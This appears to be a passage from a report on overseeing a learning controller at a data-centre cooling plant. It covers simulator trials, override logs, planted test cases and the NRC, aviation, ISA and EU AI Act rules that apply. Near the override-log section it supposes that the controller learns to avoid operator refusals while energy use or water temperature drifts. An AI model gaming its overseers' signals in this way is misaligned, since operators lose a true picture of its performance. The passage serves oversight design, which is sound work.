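The correlation measures how similar a crew's results are to each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). At 0.25, the 60 runs count as 30 independent runs, and the upper limit rises to about 10%. At 1, they count as 12, and the limit is 22%.

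Retraining weakens the inference further because the trials tested a controller that no longer exists. Suppose the engineers release two new versions during the trial, and each of the three versions gets 20 runs. If a version has no failures in its 20 runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is 14%. The engineers may pool the 60 runs only if they have good reason to think that all three versions fail equally often. Replaying old upsets can show that two versions propose nearly the same setpoints, but it does not show how operators will respond to the differences.

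A small trial of a dozen crews is well worth running because it can reveal problems, although no result from it could show that failures are rare. If a confusing label misleads 20% of crews, a trial with 12 crews has a 93% chance of revealing the problem at least once. If it misleads 5%, the chance is only 46%. A single crew that reaches a dangerous mismatch also proves that the mismatch is possible, however often it occurs.

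### A control-room upgrade in a nearly full-scale simulator

Kovesdi, Mohon and Wilhite (2023) describe such a trial in *Human and Technology Integration Evaluation of Advanced Automation and Data Visualization*. Their team at Idaho National Laboratory helped a US nuclear plant evaluate new digital controls and displays. The laboratory reproduced most of a control room with glass touch panels and the new screens, and ran the same plant models as the site's training simulator.

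The project divided the work among four teams. One designed the screens and revised the procedures, a second planned and ran the human-factors work, a third, made up of licensed operators and other end users, tested the result, and a fourth ran the simulator. Specialists and operators first tried earlier versions of the screens. In February 2023, the project did a dry run to check the equipment and recording methods before the main test, which it called preliminary validation.

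The main pass/fail test was whether a crew could complete certain manual actions in the time the plant allowed. The researchers had diagrammed the steps in each action and estimated how long they would take. They distinguished events that are obvious at once from those that emerge gradually. A loss of outside power darkens the control room and sets off a recognisable pattern of alarms, so the crew hardly has to diagnose it. The crew has to investigate a leak of unknown size, and the time limit has to allow for that.

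Each scenario followed the same procedure:

1. The researchers told the operators that the test concerned the screens and procedures and not their own performance.
2. The crew worked without interruption while one researcher timed the critical actions on the diagram. A member of the simulator team took separate times, and the simulator's own records provided another check.
3. Two others recorded the crew's actions, and an engineer with 30 years of experience in nuclear operations watched its teamwork.
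4. The operators rated their workload, their situation awareness, the difficulty of the task and the usability of the system, then discussed the run with the researchers.

The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. They used all the ratings to diagnose problems, not to decide whether the design passed.

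The arrangement had some limits. Operators pointed to the older controls and described their actions because the glass versions did not respond realistically. The simulator team imitated some of the planned automation, so the researchers could observe how the crew kept track of it but could not test the automation itself. The validation operators had also tested earlier versions of the displays. That is suitable for a preliminary trial, but under the NRC's criteria the final one would need different people. The cooling plant could easily copy the independent timing and the uninterrupted runs.

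*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) reports two simulator experiments at the NRC on a choice closer to the cooling plant's. Participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews that followed emergency procedures. The experiments compared management by consent, the equivalent of *act with consent*, with management by exception, in which the automation goes ahead unless the operator objects.

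Management by exception, the higher level of automation, did not reliably reduce workload. In some scenarios it increased time pressure and overall workload, particularly for simpler tasks. It sped up responses in some situations but not others. Participants' trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the two levels overall, but their prior trust predicted how they used it. Heart and brain recordings showed some effects that the questionnaires did not.

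These findings are a reason not to assume that operators' workload will fall once the controller no longer requires their consent. The plant should measure workload in each mode, including during some simple tasks, where extra automation might seem harmless. The experiments used automation that did not learn, so they do not show how workload varies as the controller's behaviour changes from month to month.

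### What to log in service

Operators' attention can fade over years, but a simulator trial lasts only a few weeks. The NRC wants plants to track human performance over time, find the cause when it worsens, and correct the problem before it compromises safety. It does not expect them to repeat the whole validation periodically. Where a plant cannot observe people in a real emergency, it can use the closest available evidence, such as simulator exercises during routine training.

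The cooling plant already needs a record of who or what opened each page and changed each mode. To interpret overrides, it should also log:

- the time, the active mode and the version of the controller;
- the setpoint the controller requested, the one the plant used, and the readings behind them;
- every acceptance, dismissal and override, with the time it ended and any reason the operator gave.

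The override rate is the easiest figure to take from such a log, but it is also easy to misread. In this invented example, the rate falls by half over six months, and the fall has two quite different possible explanations. All figures except those in the last row are for 1,000 decisions by the controller.

| | First month | Later, if the controller improved | Later, if the crew became less attentive |
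|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad decisions** | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| **Bad decisions overridden** | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| **Good decisions overridden** | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Override rate** | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| **Bad decisions that took effect** | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| **Planted errors caught, out of 20** | 16 | 16 | 8 |

Half as many bad decisions reach the plant if the controller has improved, but three times as many do if the crew has stopped checking its decisions. Engineers could find out which has happened by reviewing every decision, but that takes a long time, and they may disagree about which decisions were bad.

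Planted test cases (last row) produce results sooner. In *act with consent*, a fixed program occasionally shows the operator a proposal that engineers know is wrong, such as 8.8 °C on a hot afternoon with the load rising. If the operator accepts it, the program blocks the setpoint and displays a message that it was a test. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners check.

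Operators should know that planted cases exist but not when to expect one. The program should never show one during an upset, and the preference model should not train on the operators' responses. The plant should not discipline individuals over the results, because that would give operators a reason to refuse anything unusual. In *act alone* there is no safe way to let a wrong setpoint take effect, so the equivalent test should be run in the simulator.

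The number of planted cases limits what they can show. A fall from 16 in 20 caught to 8 in 20 is unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 16 to 14 could easily be. With 20 cases, a catch rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 94%. The cases may also keep operators more alert, which is useful, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the testing continues.

This test would not detect a third explanation for a falling override rate. The controller may have learned to avoid refusals, leaving even attentive operators little to reject while energy use slowly rises or the water runs closer to its limit. The engineers should therefore read the override log together with the process results. They should also compare periods with similar conditions, since the rate can fall because the weather is mild, experienced operators have returned from leave, or the controller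 has spent more time in *act alone*, where it does not request approval.

### US nuclear rules and guidance

Rules for the shared interface come from several sources, only some of which are law. In the United States, the research letters by O'Hara, Higgins and their colleagues state that binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. The letters themselves are not regulatory guidance, although the NRC may use them when it decides what to do next.

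New commercial reactors licensed under the federal rules called Part 53 must meet the requirements in *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The design must reflect state-of-the-art human-factors engineering, and the applicant must describe the roles of people and automation. Licensed operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from where they are. The design must also directly indicate the position of relief and safety valves that matter to safety, which the light at Three Mile Island did not do. These requirements apply to a plant that uses a learning controller, although the rule does not mention such controllers.

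*The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026), written by NRC employees, explains that the NRC adjusts the depth of its Part 53 reviews to a design's safety significance, novelty and demands on people. The paper mentions highly automated designs among those that deserve the closest attention. A learning controller with authority over a safety function would therefore probably receive a thorough review.

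The NRC's detailed criteria are guidance for its reviewers. The validation criteria described above date from 2012. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), the companion document on displays, alarms and automation, is more recent. It adds a section on how the parts of an interface work together, but the automation section is not among the listed updates. So the gaps in guidance that Higgins and colleagues found in the previous edition, such as on how many configurations to allow and when to switch between them, probably remain.

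### Aviation guidance and process-industry standards

Aviation guidance has addressed adaptive automation for longer. O'Hara and Higgins reproduce nine guidelines from a 2003 FAA design standard. One recommends giving the most help when workload is highest, and another warns against starting the automation unexpectedly or when the user may not want it. A trigger based on workload can easily satisfy the first and violate the second, and the guidelines do not set thresholds. NASA's spacecraft standard is more specific about displays and requires that operators be able to see the automation's status, including any change in its level. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper, also guidance, that distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works as part of a team with one.

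In the process industries, the main documents are consensus standards. ISA-101 covers the design and upkeep of operator displays. ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, cover alarms, from deciding which ones a plant needs to auditing how they perform. These standards are voluntary unless a law, permit or contract makes them compulsory, though a plant that ignored them might struggle to defend its design after an accident. For the cooling plant, they are a sound basis for ranking alarms and controlling changes to that ranking. They were written mainly for conventional control systems, so the plant would still need its own rules for retraining the controller and for displays that change with an operator's habits.

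### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. A stop button would therefore not be enough if operators could not tell when to use it.

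These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, only days before the original deadline, postponed them. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by the product legislation listed in Annex I.

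The National Law Review places critical infrastructure under the earlier date and products such as medical devices under the later one. Machinery needs particular care because *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, treats it as a special case.

Whether the cooling plant's controller would count as high-risk depends on what it is used for. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in, for example, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This may include a controller that protects the cooling of a major data centre, but might not include one that only saves energy in an office building. The company should settle this before the desk review, because adding an effective override or a usable log later would mean repeating much of the testing.

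According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), organisations that deploy high-risk AI, such as the company running the plant, must still ensure that the people overseeing it are competent. Providers no longer have to follow a European Commission template for their plans to monitor systems in use. A provider can therefore build its plan around override logs and planted test cases.
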